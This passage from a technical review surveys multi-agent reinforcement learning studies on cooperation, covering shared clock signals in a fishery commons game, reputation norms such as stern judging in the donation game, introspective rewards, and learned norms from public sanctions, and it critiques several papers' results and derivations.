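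The main test was a game between two teams of two. Each agent chooses "access" or "yield", and the four combinations give the team's move: rock, paper, scissors or a fourth move called "well". "Well" is a poor move because one of the others is never worse and sometimes better. A coordinated team plays the other three equally often and never plays "well". Agents that choose independently can't do this. The team plays "well" when both agents choose access, and if each sometimes chooses access, both will sometimes do so at once.

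Before training, each team made all four moves about equally often. After training with the signal, Chen and colleagues sampled 5,000 random vectors, which divided into three regions of roughly equal size, one for each good move. In a four-step version in which agents received their total reward only at the end, teams with the signal again learned to avoid the bad move. Teams without it averaged 0 against each other but lost on average to teams with it. The two teams received different signals. Opponents who could see a team's signal could learn to predict its moves.

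The mutual-information term rewards agents for making the signal visible in their behaviour, but they must learn from the game's reward which behaviour is useful. These aims can conflict, because four equally frequent moves can reveal more about the signal than three. Too much weight on the term could therefore encourage a team to play badly.

The evidence that the mutual-information term helps is also weak. In a chase game with two predators and two prey, predators trained with an existing method scored 3.07 against prey trained with the same method. Adding the shared signal raised the score to 3.14, and adding the term as well raised it to 3.32. The reported spread was about 0.5, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

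### Shared randomness in newer systems

Many current systems use one neural network for all agents. If that network is deterministic, agents that receive the same observations and the same random number all choose the same action. Cigler and Faltings's agents avoid this because each decides at random whether to give up after a collision and stores the result in its own table.

In *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen, 2026), each agent instead draws its own number at every step and shows it to all the others. The numbers rank the agents, and the network hides information about lower-ranked agents from those above them, so agents with the same network can act differently. In a game where two agents succeed only by choosing different actions, this method succeeded every time, while deterministic methods succeeded about half the time. However,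 agents trained in pairs with three available actions failed when a third agent joined.

A shared signal can also help agents that learn from recorded behaviour. Suppose one agent goes while the other waits in half the recordings, and they swap roles in the other half. Both patterns are good, but if each agent independently copies how often it went, they will both go or both wait half the time. Lee, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation*, address this with a variant in which all agents use the same random signal to select the same pattern. They also find that the central model the agents learn from can blend two patterns into an action that fits neither, so their main method separates the patterns before the agents start learning from the model.

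According to *Learning to Coordinate via Quantum Entanglement in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents that can't communicate or use quantum effects have the widest range of joint behaviour when they share randomness. But that doesn't give them a reason to follow the shared signal. *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (2025) defines correlated policies through a random seed that stays the same for a whole episode. It aims for coarse correlated equilibria, in which an agent might still gain by changing its action after seeing the seed.

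## A fishery where agents see a shared clock

What a fishing fleet catches today reduces what it can catch tomorrow, whereas collisions on a radio channel don't affect its later use. Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021), in *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, tested whether a shared number could help up to 64 independent learners preserve a fish stock. They kept the agents' rewards and learning algorithm the same and only added an arbitrary number, visible to every agent, that repeated in a fixed cycle like the day of the week.

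The idea comes from human communities, such as shepherds who graze their animals on particular days. Danassis and colleagues cite Elinor Ostrom's field research, which found that communities with lasting shared resources often have rules about who may harvest. Such rules can also set harvest times.

### How the stock grows and collapses

At every step, each agent chooses an effort between 0 and 1. Let *s* be the current stock, *S* the level at which the stock settles if nobody fishes, and *E* the agents' total effort. The total catch *H* and the next stock *s′* are

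$$H = \frac{s}{2S}\,E, \qquad s' = (s-H)\,e^{\,r\left(1-\frac{s-H}{S}\right)}.$$

If the first formula gives more than *s*, the fleet catches the whole stock. Fish are easier to catch when there are many of them, so the same effort yields half as much from half the stock. The growth rate *r* is 1 in the main experiments, so a nearly empty stock multiplies by about 2.7 per step, while a stock at *S* doesn't grow.

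The agents divide the catch in proportion to their efforts. Fish sell for a price of 1 and effort costs nothing, so an agent's reward is its catch, and the group's welfare is the total catch. The fishery is a social dilemma because an agent that fishes harder keeps all of its extra catch, while the smaller stock hurts everybody.

Danassis and colleagues derive two thresholds for a fleet of *N* agents that all fish at full effort. If *S* is at most *N*/2, they wipe out the stock in one step. The paper calls this the limit of immediate depletion. The limit of sustainable harvesting is

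$$S = \frac{e^r N}{2(e^r-1)},$$

or about 0.79*N* when *r* is 1. Above it, the stock survives even if everybody always fishes at full effort. Between the two limits, full effort destroys the stock gradually.

The paper describes each environment by a multiplier *M*, which is *S* divided by the limit of sustainable harvesting. Immediate depletion is possible when *M* is about 0.63 or lower. Although the paper doesn't mention it, a stock fished at a constant average effort survives only if that effort is below *M*. With four agents and *M* = 0.5, *S* is about 1.58. If all four fish at full effort, they take the whole stock at once. If only two do and the others don't fish, the two catch 1, and the remaining 0.58 grows to about 1.09 by the next step.

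A stock can survive and still yield very little, because a small stock is hard to catch. The same equations give the best possible catch. Over a long period, the total catch nearly equals the total growth, so the fleet should always leave the amount of fish that grows most. This amount is about 43% of *S*, and maintaining it requires an average effort of about 0.68*M* and yields about 0.33*S* per step.

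### What the agents see and how they learn

Each agent observes its own effort and reward from the previous step and the current value of the clock. It doesn't see the stock, the number of agents or what the others do. If it fished and the fleet didn't take everything, it could still work out the previous stock relative to *S*, because its reward divided by its effort equals *s*/(2*S*).

The clock counts from 1 to *G* and then repeats, starting each episode at a random value. In most experiments *G* equals the number of agents. The comparison groups see a constant instead.

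Each agent has its own neural network with two layers of 64 neurons and learns through proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far a policy can change in one update. The discount factor is 0.99. An episode ends after 500 steps or when the stock is practically gone. Training lasts at most 5,000 episodes, but stops early if 200 episodes in a row reach at least 475 steps and the average reward stays within 5%. Danassis and colleagues repeated every simulation eight times and averaged the last ten episodes.

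### Why the average gain is so large

For groups of 8 to 64 agents, the clock raised the total catch by an average of 258% across 44 combinations of group size and *M*. The largest gain was 3,306%, but the median was only about 19%. Four combinations account for three quarters of the sum of the 44 gains.

| Agents | *M* | Catch without clock | Catch with clock | Gain | Steps survived without clock |
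|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4 | 4.7 | 160 | 3,306% | 11 |
| 16 | 0.4 | 5.8 | 130 | 2,158% | 6 |
| 64 | 0.9 | 101 | 1,517 | 1,401% | 53 |
| 64 | 1.0 | 297 | 5,351 | 1,700% | 500 |

In the first three rows, the agents without the clock wiped out the stock early in the episode and earned nothing afterwards. Almost any group that keeps fishing for all 500 steps would catch many times as much, so the percentages mainly reflect how little the comparison group caught. With the clock, the 8 agents got about 38% of the best possible catch and the 16 agents about 16%.

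The result in the last row has a different cause. At *M* = 1.0 the stock survives full effort but shrinks to very little. Without the clock, all 64 agents fished at or near full effort. According to the equations, a fleet at a steady 90% effort would catch about 5,300, close to what the group with the clock caught. A small reduction in effort was therefore enough to multiply the catch by 18.

That restraint may not be stable. If one of 64 agents at 90% effort switches to full effort and the others don't react, its long-run catch rises by about 10%, while each of the others loses about 1%. Training in this setting stopped after about 2,000 episodes on average, so it is unclear whether the agents would have discovered the advantage of full effort later.

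In a few settings, the clock reduced the catch. With two agents, the catch fell by 9% at *M* = 0.5 and by 5% at *M* = 0.6. In a separate set of runs with 64 agents and a growth rate of 2, the clock raised the catch nearly sevenfold at *M* = 1.0 but reduced it by 7% at *M* = 1.2.

### Survival and speed

The clock widened the range of *M* in which the agents preserved the stock by 46% on average and by 300% at most. These figures are easier to interpret than the welfare average because they don't depend on how little the failing groups caught. With 32 agents, every group with the clock lasted the full 500 steps from *M* = 0.7 upward. Without the clock, all groups lasted that long only from *M* = 1.0, where the stock survives whatever the agents do. The clock helped less with 64 agents, where groups that had it survived at *M* = 0.9 but failed at 0.8.

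Where fish were scarce (*M* up to 1), groups with the clock met the stopping rule 13% sooner on average and up to 53% sooner. Where fish were abundant, they took 14% longer. Danassis and colleagues suggest that agents learn easily without help when they can't destroy the stock. But at *M* = 1.1, agents without the clock all learned to fish hard, and groups of 32 agents with the clock took 50% longer to train but ended with a 31% larger catch.

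### Rotas and rest periods

The paper shows a group of four agents that learned to take turns, using a four-value clock and *M* = 0.5. Agents 1 and 3 fished when the clock showed 1 or 3, and agents 2 and 4 fished when it showed 2 or 4. Nobody had programmed this arrangement or told the agents what the numbers meant. In a comparable group without the clock, all four agents fished at every step, with an average effort of about 40%.

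The rota itself added little to the catch. Across the eight repetitions in this setting, groups with the clock caught only 4% more, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This may be because the catch in the equations depends only on total effort, so two agents at full effort take exactly as much as four at half effort. Two transmitters on one channel, by contrast, block each other. In the fishery, taking turns can help only if it leads the agents to a better total or makes that total easier to learn.

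The same applies to the rest period that the paper reports for two agents with a three-value clock. One agent fished at the first value, the other at the second, and neither at the third, which let the stock recover. At *M* = 0.5, full-effort turns without a rest would put average effort at the limit the stock can withstand. The rest lowers average effort to one third. If both agents fish at full effort on their turns, the equations give a long-run catch of about 90% of the maximum. But two agents that each fished constantly at one third effort would get more than 99% of the maximum.

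Danassis and colleagues compare the rest period to a theorem in their paper that the best total effort is always either the maximum or zero. The theorem can't be right for this fishery, because at *M* = 0.5 maximum effort by both agents removes the entire stock in one step, and a fleet that followed the theorem could fish only once. The proof leaves out the case where the quantity that determines whether effort should be the maximum or zero is itself zero. Any effort then satisfies the proof's condition, and this is the case at the best steady catch.

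For larger groups, the paper sorts agents by effort into idle (below 0.33), moderate, and active (0.66 or more). With the clock, 61% of agents in groups of 8 were idle at a given step and 30% were active. Without it, about 84% were moderate. These figures come from the scarcest environment in which each kind of group preserved the stock, so *M* differs between the two. The split remains when both have *M* = 0.5, where groups of 8 averaged 3.7 idle and 3.3 active agents with the clock, and 0.4 idle and 0.9 active without it.

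For groups of 32, the paper compares agents with the clock, 38% of them idle and 44% active, to agents without it, 100% of them active. But the figures with the clock are from *M* = 0.6, and the figure without it is from *M* = 1.0. At *M* = 1.0, about 30 of the 32 agents were active even with the clock.

### How much the clock influenced the agents

To test whether agents used the clock, the researchers adapted the causal influence of communication, a measure Lowe and colleagues designed for agents that send each other messages. The adapted measure estimates the mutual information between the clock and an agent's effort.

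1. Generate 100 random combinations of previous effort and reward.
2. Pair each combination with every clock value, and sample 100 actions from the agent's policy for each pair.
3. Sort the actions into intervals of effort, and calculate how strongly the distribution over these intervals depends on the clock value.

The researchers set the clock value themselves and keep the other inputs fixed, so any dependence they find is an effect of the clock. In groups of 8, the measure was about 0.04 where no group preserved the stock, rose to 1.01 at *M* = 0.4 and fell to 0.10 at *M* = 1.2. Danassis and colleagues conclude that agents rely on the clock more when coordination is harder. Groups of 16 broadly fit this pattern, but groups of 64 don't, since the measure rose from 0.21 at *M* = 0.8 to 0.33 at *M* = 1.0 and was still 0.30 at *M* = 1.2.

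The measure shows that agents respond to the clock, but not that they use it to coordinate. One way to test this would be to give each agent a private clock with its own random starting value. These agents could still vary their effort over time, but couldn't use their clocks to coordinate. If they did as well as agents with a shared clock, the benefit would come from the extra input. This is plausible because the networks may take longer to learn full effort if they must learn it separately for every clock value. The paper doesn't report this comparison.

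### Other clock lengths and another algorithm

A designer may not know how many agents there are, so Danassis and colleagues also tested clocks of different lengths with groups of 32 agents. The gains below are averages over *M* = 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9.

| Clock values | Gain in catch | Reduction in training time |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 263% | 22% |
| 23 | 255% | 38% |
| 32 | 341% | 36% |
| 41 | 416% | 41% |
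| 48 | 474% | 36% |

The lengths 23 and 41 are prime, so agents can't divide the cycle into equal turns. The clock still helped, so its length doesn't need to match the size of the group. Longer clocks generally did better, and the researchers suggest that the additional values allow more joint strategies, including rest periods. Unlike in the channel-access algorithm, more values didn't slow learning.

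The clock did not help agents that used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), another common method for continuous actions. These agents never learned to preserve the stock in any environment, with or without the clock. Danassis and colleagues suspect that PPO succeeded because it limits each policy change, which makes a disastrous jump in effort less likely. A shared signal may therefore help only agents that already learn gradually enough to keep the stock alive for a while.

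### Work since 2021

Later studies have extended the fishery and examined turn-taking in other games, but those described here don't repeat the clock experiment. *AI-driven Prices for Externalities and Sustainability in Production Markets* (Danassis, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) added several kinds of fish, agents with different skills and a market where a learning policymaker sets the prices. The policymaker therefore changes what the agents earn as well as what they see. When fish were scarce, its prices preserved the stocks much better than ordinary market prices did.

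*The Coordination Gap* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that have no shared signal. In its game, 2 to 10 independent Q-learners repeatedly race for one prize. A lone winner gets the full prize, agents in a partial tie get less, and nobody gets anything if all arrive together. On the paper's main measure of turn-taking, the trained agents scored 34% to 74% below agents that moved at random. Even when they could see who won the previous race, ten agents took turns only about as well as a group in which two agents alternate perfectly and the other eight never win.

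The researchers list the lack of a coordination signal among the likely causes, along with the difficulty of learning that losing now can lead to gains later. They didn't test a signal, so this supports the case for a clock only indirectly. Their results also show that equal totals are poor evidence of a rota, because fairness scores often exceeded 0.9 while turn-taking was worse than chance. The fishery agents had nearly equal catches with and without the clock, so the rota is visible only in the record of who fished at which clock value.

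Agents can also learn to take turns without a clock. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) gave agents an intrinsic reward for reputation in a game where a group must maintain a public good. The agents took turns more when they could identify one another, and groups that took turns more performed better. Human groups also took turns more when players were identifiable. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) instead trained a central planner to decide how local groups share their resources, while the members still chose their own strategies.

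## Public reputations and a reward for how one's strategy fares against itself

Unlike a clock, a public reputation reflects how an agent has treated others, so agents that rarely meet the same partner twice can use it to decide whom to help. In *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021) tested whether independent Q-learners would learn to do this on their own. The learners mostly did not, so the researchers added fixed agents and an intrinsic reward.

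### The donation game under stern judging

In the donation game, a form of Prisoner's Dilemma, two randomly matched agents each choose whether to cooperate. Cooperating reduces an agent's own reward by *c* and increases its partner's by a larger amount *b*. With *c* = 1 and *b* = 5, each agent gets 4 if both cooperate and 0 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets −1 and its partner gets 5. After each encounter, the agents get new partners.

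Every agent has a public reputation of 0 or 1. An action rule specifies whether an agent cooperates or defects for each of the four combinations of its own reputation and its partner's, so there are 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 rules. A social norm specifies an agent's new reputation for each combination of its action and its partner's reputation, so there are also 16 norms. The paper numbers both rules and norms by reading their four entries as a binary number. Under rule 0, an agent always defects, and under rule 15, it always cooperates. Under rule 5, it cooperates only with partners whose reputation is 1, and under rule 10, only with partners whose reputation is 0.

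The main experiments use norm 9, known as stern judging. It assigns these new reputations:

| | Partner's reputation is 1 | Partner's reputation is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 0 | 1 |

If 1 means "good", an agent is good when it has just helped a good partner or refused to help a bad one. Agents with rule 5 always do one or the other, so they stay good apart from rare labelling errors. When everybody uses rule 5, everybody cooperates. An agent that defects against a good partner saves 1, but its next partner withholds a benefit of 5.

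But if everybody always defects, a good reputation brings no benefit and a lone cooperator only loses by cooperating. Stern judging therefore turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into something like a Stag Hunt, in which both cooperation and defection are stable.

The paper doesn't say how many agents must respond to reputations before a good one is worth having, but the payoffs and the norm give the answer. Let *d* be the amount by which a good reputation raises the probability that the next partner cooperates. Cooperating with a good partner then pays if

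$$\gamma\, b\, d > c.$$

With *b* = 5, *c* = 1 and the paper's discount factor of 0.99, *d* must be above about 0.20. This threshold is much lower than the 3/4 in the standard Stag Hunt, but it is not necessarily easier to reach, because only cooperation that depends on reputation counts toward *d*. Agents that cooperate at random half the time treat good and bad partners alike, so their *d* is 0.

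### Why the learners failed

Anastassacos and colleagues trained ten Q-learners for 10,000 episodes of 200 random encounters each, and averaged 20 runs for each setting. A central observer applied stern judging throughout. At a benefit-to-cost ratio of 10, the agents reached only about 40% cooperation. At a ratio of 5, they did barely better than under norm 0, which gives everyone a bad reputation whatever they do.

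According to the paper, evolutionary models, in which agents copy others who do well, predict about 70% cooperation at a ratio of 5, though another passage gives 75%. But in a written description of the paper's chart, the theoretical prediction is almost no cooperation at 5 and close to 100% at 10. The shortfall at 10 is therefore better established than the one at 5.

When training starts, *d* is near 0, so defection earns more. The learners also have no reason to agree on which label is good. Stern judging stays the same if the two labels are swapped, and a population that uses rule 10, with everybody's reputation at 0, cooperates as fully as one that uses rule 5. But an agent with rule 5 and one with rule 10 defect against each other. If half the agents use each rule, *d* is again 0.

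The learners may also have trouble detecting the value of a reputation. As the paper describes them, their Q-tables distinguish situations only by the partner's reputation, not the agent's own. An agent's current action therefore has almost no effect on the next situation in its table, so the Q-learning update gives cooperation no direct credit for the better treatment that follows one encounter later.

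### Seeding the population with fixed agents

The first remedy was to replace some of the learners with fixed agents, called seeds, that always use rule 5. Without seeds, every learner ended up always defecting. When two of the ten agents were seeds, every learner adopted rule 5, but one seed was not enough.

The condition for *d* explains the sudden change. While the other learners still defect, only the seeds respond to reputations. A learner has nine possible partners, so two seeds give a *d* of 2/9, or 22%, which is just above the threshold, while one seed gives only 11%. Anastassacos and colleagues found that about 20% was enough in populations of other sizes too.

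The seeds work because they cooperate selectively. Fixed agents that cooperated with everybody would add nothing to *d*, so they would give the learners no reason to cooperate. Seeds also establish what the labels mean, and no learner adopted rule 10 when seeds were present. Nobody can earn a good reputation under norm 0, so the seeds never cooperate, and the learners defected as before.

A designer must be able to place these seed agents in the population and accept their losses. In a population of defectors, about half the labels are good at any time, because a defector is labelled good whenever it meets a bad partner. Each seed agent therefore cooperates at a loss in about half of its encounters until the learners respond.

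### Rewarding a strategy for how it does against itself

The second remedy adds an intrinsic reward that the researchers call introspective. After each encounter, an agent calculates what it would have earned against a copy of itself with the same reputation. It learns from

$$R_i = (1-\alpha)U_i + \alpha S_i,$$

where *U<sub>i</sub>* is its payoff from the actual encounter, *S<sub>i</sub>* is its payoff against the copy and *α* is the level of introspection. The paper prints the two weights the other way round. But it treats *α* = 1 as full introspection and reports that all agents defect at *α* = 0, which fits only the version above.

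Suppose an agent with rule 5 and a good reputation meets a defector that also has a good reputation. The agent cooperates and gets −1. Against a copy of itself it would get 4, so at *α* = 0.6 it learns from a reward of 0.4 × (−1) + 0.6 × 4 = 2. An agent that always defects would get 0 against both the defector and its own copy. Introspection can therefore make cooperation worthwhile before anybody reciprocates. It also doesn't require an agent to observe its partner's payoffs, as the prosocial reward in the Stag Hunt does, although the agent must know the payoffs of the game.

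Anastassacos and colleagues relate the formula to populations in which similar agents meet more often than they would by chance. An agent that met a copy of itself with probability *α* would earn this reward on average.

With *b* = 5, introspection alone raised cooperation to at most 75%. The paper gives both 0.6 and 0.8 as the best value of *α*. At *α* = 1, the agents ignored the game's payoffs, and cooperation was close to 50%.

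Introspection doesn't determine what the labels mean, because rules 5 and 10 both earn 4 against themselves. At *α* = 0.6, about 45% of agents learned rule 5, 38% learned rule 10 and 13% always defected. If every population had contained this mixture, only about 40% of choices would have been cooperative. The paper reports a higher rate, which suggests that some populations agreed on what the labels meant while others split.

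The two remedies therefore complement each other. With *α* = 0.6, seeding 5% of the population was enough to produce at least 90% cooperation. This experiment must have used a larger population than the ten agents the paper describes, since 5% of ten is less than one agent. A few seeds can have this effect because they only need to tip the agents' choice between two labels, while introspection gives them the reason to cooperate.

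The researchers didn't test what happens when the introspective reward ends. If nearly everybody has settled on rule 5, cooperation is an equilibrium of the original game and could survive. A divided population would probably return to defection, since *d* in the mixture above is only about 0.07.

### When agents also judge one another

In the harder version, a randomly chosen third agent assigns both reputations after each encounter, instead of a central observer applying stern judging. The agents have to learn how to judge as well as how to act, and they receive no reward for judging well.

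Without help, the learners defected. Reputations then contained no useful information, which made it even harder to learn a norm. Even when seeds made up half the population, the learners cooperated with one another only 30% of the time. The best combination in the paper, 50% seeds with *α* = 0.6, reached 80%.

In that setting, the agents settled on norm 3 about 75% of the time, together with rule 5. Norm 3, also called image scoring, makes an agent good if it has just cooperated and bad if it has just defected, whoever its partner was. The incentives don't support Anastassacos and colleagues' description of this combination as a stable equilibrium. Under norm 3, an agent that refuses to help a bad partner becomes bad itself. If a good reputation is worth the payoff an agent gives up to help a good partner, it is also worth giving up the same payoff to help a bad one, so always cooperating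 does better than rule 5. The fixed half of the population may have kept the combination in place.

A designer who uses a central observer still has to make choices about fairness. *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (2024) divides Q-learners into two groups and considers norms that are stricter about interactions within a group than between groups. Under such norms, two agents can act the same way and get different reputations because of their group membership.

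### Learned reputations that scale the reward

Ren, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, also let agents learn to judge, but built the judgments into the reward. They placed 400 agents on a square grid, where each plays with its four neighbours. Every agent has one policy for cooperating and another for rating its neighbours. An agent's reputation *P* is a running average of these ratings, between 0 and 1, and the agent learns from

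$$r = \left[\beta + (1-\beta)P\right] r_{\text{game}}.$$

Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning*, tested the method with *β* = 0.5. In the harder of their two Prisoner's Dilemmas, the payoffs are 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 1.3 for a lone defector and −0.3 for a lone cooperator. A defector with a reputation of 0 then learns from a reward of 0.65 when it exploits a cooperator, while a cooperator with a reputation of 1 still learns from a reward of 1 for mutual cooperation. The agents are in effect learning a Stag Hunt, in which cooperating earns more than defecting if more than about 46% of neighbours cooperate.

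Ren and colleagues also tested agents that could see reputations but learned only from the game's payoffs. This separates the effect of the public signal from that of the intrinsic reward. The table shows the resulting levels of cooperation.

| | Milder dilemma (1.1, −0.1) | Harder dilemma (1.3, −0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| No reputation | 0% | 0% |
| Reputation visible only | 95% | 0% |
| Reputation visible and in the reward | 100% | 98% |

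The numbers in brackets are the payoffs of a lone defector and a lone cooperator. Seeing reputations was enough when defection was only slightly tempting, but the agents also needed the reward when the temptation was stronger.

The agents also received a penalty for rating a neighbour differently from how others rated it. A small penalty produced the most cooperation. In one of the harder games, cooperation was lowest when agreement had the same weight as payoffs, so putting too much weight on consensus about reputations can reduce cooperation.

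Song and colleagues do without the reward for reputation. Their agents pass assessments to their neighbours in a network, revise them after playing, and learn both how to assess and how to act. They report that cooperation and a shared norm emerge together among ten such agents in several kinds of network. The training objective also contains a term that pulls an agent's assessments toward its neighbours' average, so the agents get some help in agreeing, although the paper describes the method as learning entirely from the game's rewards.

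### Cooperation without an added reward

Other recent work finds that reputations can be enough under different learning conditions. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Q-learners that see a partner's reputation with probability *q* and treat unknown partners as good. They prove that, under image scoring, cooperating only with good partners is stable exactly when *γq* > *c*/*b*. When reputations are fully visible, the condition for stern judging and seven related norms is *γ* > *c*/*b*.

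Anastassacos and colleagues' agents met that second condition, since 0.99 is well above 1/5, but they had difficulty reaching cooperation. In Geng and colleagues' simulations, 100 agents with the same costs and benefits started from defection and still learned to cooperate with good partners.

Several differences could explain this. Geng and colleagues' agents consider their own reputation, so their Q-tables can record that a good reputation leads to better treatment. In the image-scoring simulation, agents had to defect against bad partners and learned only how to treat good ones. This requirement excluded rule 10 and fixed the labels' meaning in advance. The agents also explored less as training went on, while those in the 2021 study chose at random 10% of the time throughout.

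Geng and colleagues' agents learn from small batches of encounters, and random variation between batches can also move them out of defection. The researchers show that, in a one-shot Stag Hunt, this variation favours cooperation in the long run if the threshold is below 1/2. In the reputation game, the threshold is about 0.20 once the labels have a fixed meaning.

In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) address the delay between an action and its effect on later partners. Their learner builds models of the other agents from public observations. It then calculates how a change in its behaviour would affect its reputation, how others would respond, and what it would gain. In a population whose members followed fixed rules, including a version of stern judging, it achieved 99% of the return from full cooperation, with no added reward. Standard learners and Ren and colleagues'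 method ended up treating partners the same regardless of reputation.

However, a single learner among fixed agents faces no uncertainty about what the labels mean. This setup is like the seeding experiment with every agent but one fixed, so it doesn't show that a whole population of such learners would agree on a norm.

In *Emergence of cooperation* (2026), agents with low reputations learn mainly from their own experience, while those with high reputations give more weight to information from neighbours. The paper finds that this promotes cooperation without rewarding it directly.

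### Agents unsure whether cooperation is worthwhile

All these agents play games in which cooperation benefits the group. *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment* (Orzan, Acar and colleagues, 2024) tested agents that can't be sure it does. Two players have four coins each and either keep or invest them. The game multiplies the investment by a factor *f* and divides the result equally between the players. If *f* is below 1, investing makes the pair poorer. Between 1 and 2, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Above 2, each player gains by investing, no matter what the other does.

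The researchers drew *f* from between 0.5 and 3.5 and added noise to the value the agents saw. The noise had a standard deviation of 2, which is large compared with that range. They updated reputations by stern judging but left them unchanged when the true *f* was below 1. The introspective reward had a weight of 90%. The table gives the share of cooperative choices by deep Q-networks.

| | *f* = 0.5 | *f* = 1.5 | *f* = 3.5 |
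|---|---|---|---|
| Exact *f* | 0% | 78% | 98% |
| Noisy *f* | 9% | 16% | 40% |
| Noisy *f*, reputation | 22% | 33% | 65% |
| Noisy *f*, introspection | 31% | 45% | 78% |
| Noisy *f*, both | 30% | 49% | 83% |
| Noisy *f*, both, half the agents fixed | 15% | 71% | 91% |

Noise reduced cooperation even where investing was in each agent's own interest. Reputation and introspection restored part of the lost cooperation, but also led agents to invest at *f* = 0.5, where two investors end up with 2 coins each instead of 4. An agent playing against its own copy gains by investing whenever *f* is above 1, and with this much noise, agents observe a true value of 0.5 as above 1 about 40% of the time. Adding fixed agents reduced this mistake when both mechanisms were used, but increased it with reputation alone.

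When tabular Q-learners knew *f* exactly, reputation was enough for cooperation at *f* = 1.5, without seeds or introspection. This seems to contradict the 2021 result. Orzan and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to a smaller difference between the payoffs of mutual cooperation and mutual defection. But their game at *f* = 1.5 is a donation game with *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, plus a fixed payment, so a good reputation is worth less than at *b* = 5. A likelier reason is that each pair plays 200 rounds in a row. A partner's reputation then mostly reflects how it just treated the same agent, so agents can reciprocate directly.

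### People and agents in Clean Up

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) reports the experiment behind the turn-taking result at the end of the previous section. It compared artificial agents with people in a game called Clean Up, in which five players collect apples worth one point each in an orchard. Pollution builds up in a nearby river and slows the growth of new apples, so somebody has to leave the orchard to clean it. Everybody benefits, but the cleaner misses out on apples.

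The researchers recruited 120 people to play in 24 groups. Each group played seven rounds in which players had distinct colours and could see how much each player had cleaned. In another seven rounds, the other players all looked alike and people saw only their own record. Half the groups started with the anonymous rounds.

The 120 artificial agents learned from apples plus an intrinsic reward for reputation:

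$$r_{\text{rep}} = -\alpha\max(\bar c - c_{\text{self}}, 0) - \beta\max(c_{\text{self}} - \bar c, 0).$$

Here *c*<sub>self</sub> is the agent's recent cleaning and *c̄* is the group's average. The weight *α* was about 2.7 and *β* about 0.18, so the penalty for falling behind the average was about 15 times the penalty for being equally far ahead. In the anonymous condition, the simulation left out cleaning by others too far away for the agent to see.

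| | People, identifiable | People, anonymous | Agents, identifiable | Agents, anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group score | 1,227 | 982 | 604 | 339 |
| Steps spent cleaning | 396 | 337 | 422 | 299 |
| Turn-taking score | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.56 |

Being identifiable raised the group score by 25% for people and 78% for agents. People and agents played versions of the game with different settings, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

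The evidence for turn-taking is weaker for people than for agents. The turn-taking score is 0 if one player does every cleaning turn and 1 if all five rotate in strict order. By the paper's formula, five players who each had an equal chance of taking any given turn would score about 0.59. The identifiable agents scored well above that, but the human groups scored close to it in both conditions. People may have shared the cleaning a little more evenly when others could see them, without following a rota.

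The agents' reward also doesn't require much cleaning, because if nobody cleans, nobody falls behind and the penalty is zero. The reward makes agents clean about as much as one another, and the apples give them a reason to clean a lot. McKee and colleagues didn't test agents that could see everyone's cleaning record but learned only from apples, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the public record from that of the reward attached to it.

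## Public records of punishment and posted rules

In the reputation experiments, agents cooperated most reliably when the researchers chose in advance which behaviour earned a good reputation. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) instead let agents learn a standard from a public record of punishments. In their Classifier Norm Model, every agent sees each punishment in the group, learns to predict what the group punishes, and earns an intrinsic reward for punishing in line with that prediction.

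Unlike the prosocial reward in the Stag Hunt, this reward doesn't require agents to see one another's payoffs, so people can take part too. Vinitsky and colleagues use road traffic as an example. A human driver can honk at a self-driving car as easily as at another person, and a shared database could record who honked at whom and why.

### Predicting what the group punishes

Agents in these games can zap one another with a short-range beam. Each time an agent has another in range, the record gains an entry with two parts, *c* and *z*. *c* is the image the agent saw just before it acted. *z* is 1 if the agent zapped the other, which counts as disapproval, and 0 if it didn't, which counts as approval.

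Each agent uses these entries to train its own classifier, a neural network whose output Ψ(*c*) estimates the probability of a zap. Over *M* entries, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{(c,z)}\left[z\log\Psi(c)+(1-z)\log\left(1-\Psi(c)\right)\right].$$

If the agent in an entry did zap, a prediction of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum and a prediction of 0.1 adds 2.3, so the classifier learns to give high probabilities to what actually happens. The intrinsic reward then depends on what the agent does and on its classifier's output for what it sees:

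$$\Omega = \begin{cases} +\alpha & \text{if it zaps and } \Psi(c) \ge 0.5\\ -\beta & \text{if it zaps and } \Psi(c) < 0.5\\ 0 & \text{if it doesn't zap.}\end{cases}$$

The researchers set *β* to twice *α*. An agent that zapped without looking would therefore gain only if the group disapproved of more than two thirds of its targets. Agents never receive the reward for behaving well themselves, so their only reason to comply is that other agents' zaps hurt them.

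The appendix describes a different training procedure, which averages the loss separately over zaps and non-zaps and so gives both groups equal weight. A classifier trained this way passes the 0.5 threshold whenever agents zap a type of target more often than average, even if most encounters with that type involve no zap. Suppose agents zap 6% of the grey agents they meet and 4% of the others, and meet both equally often. The ideal classifier then gives about 0.55 for grey agents and 0.44 for the rest. Grey agents count as disapproved of, although 94% of encounters with them involve no zap, so a small accidental difference in early behaviour is enough to start a norm.

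### Two games with several ways to cooperate

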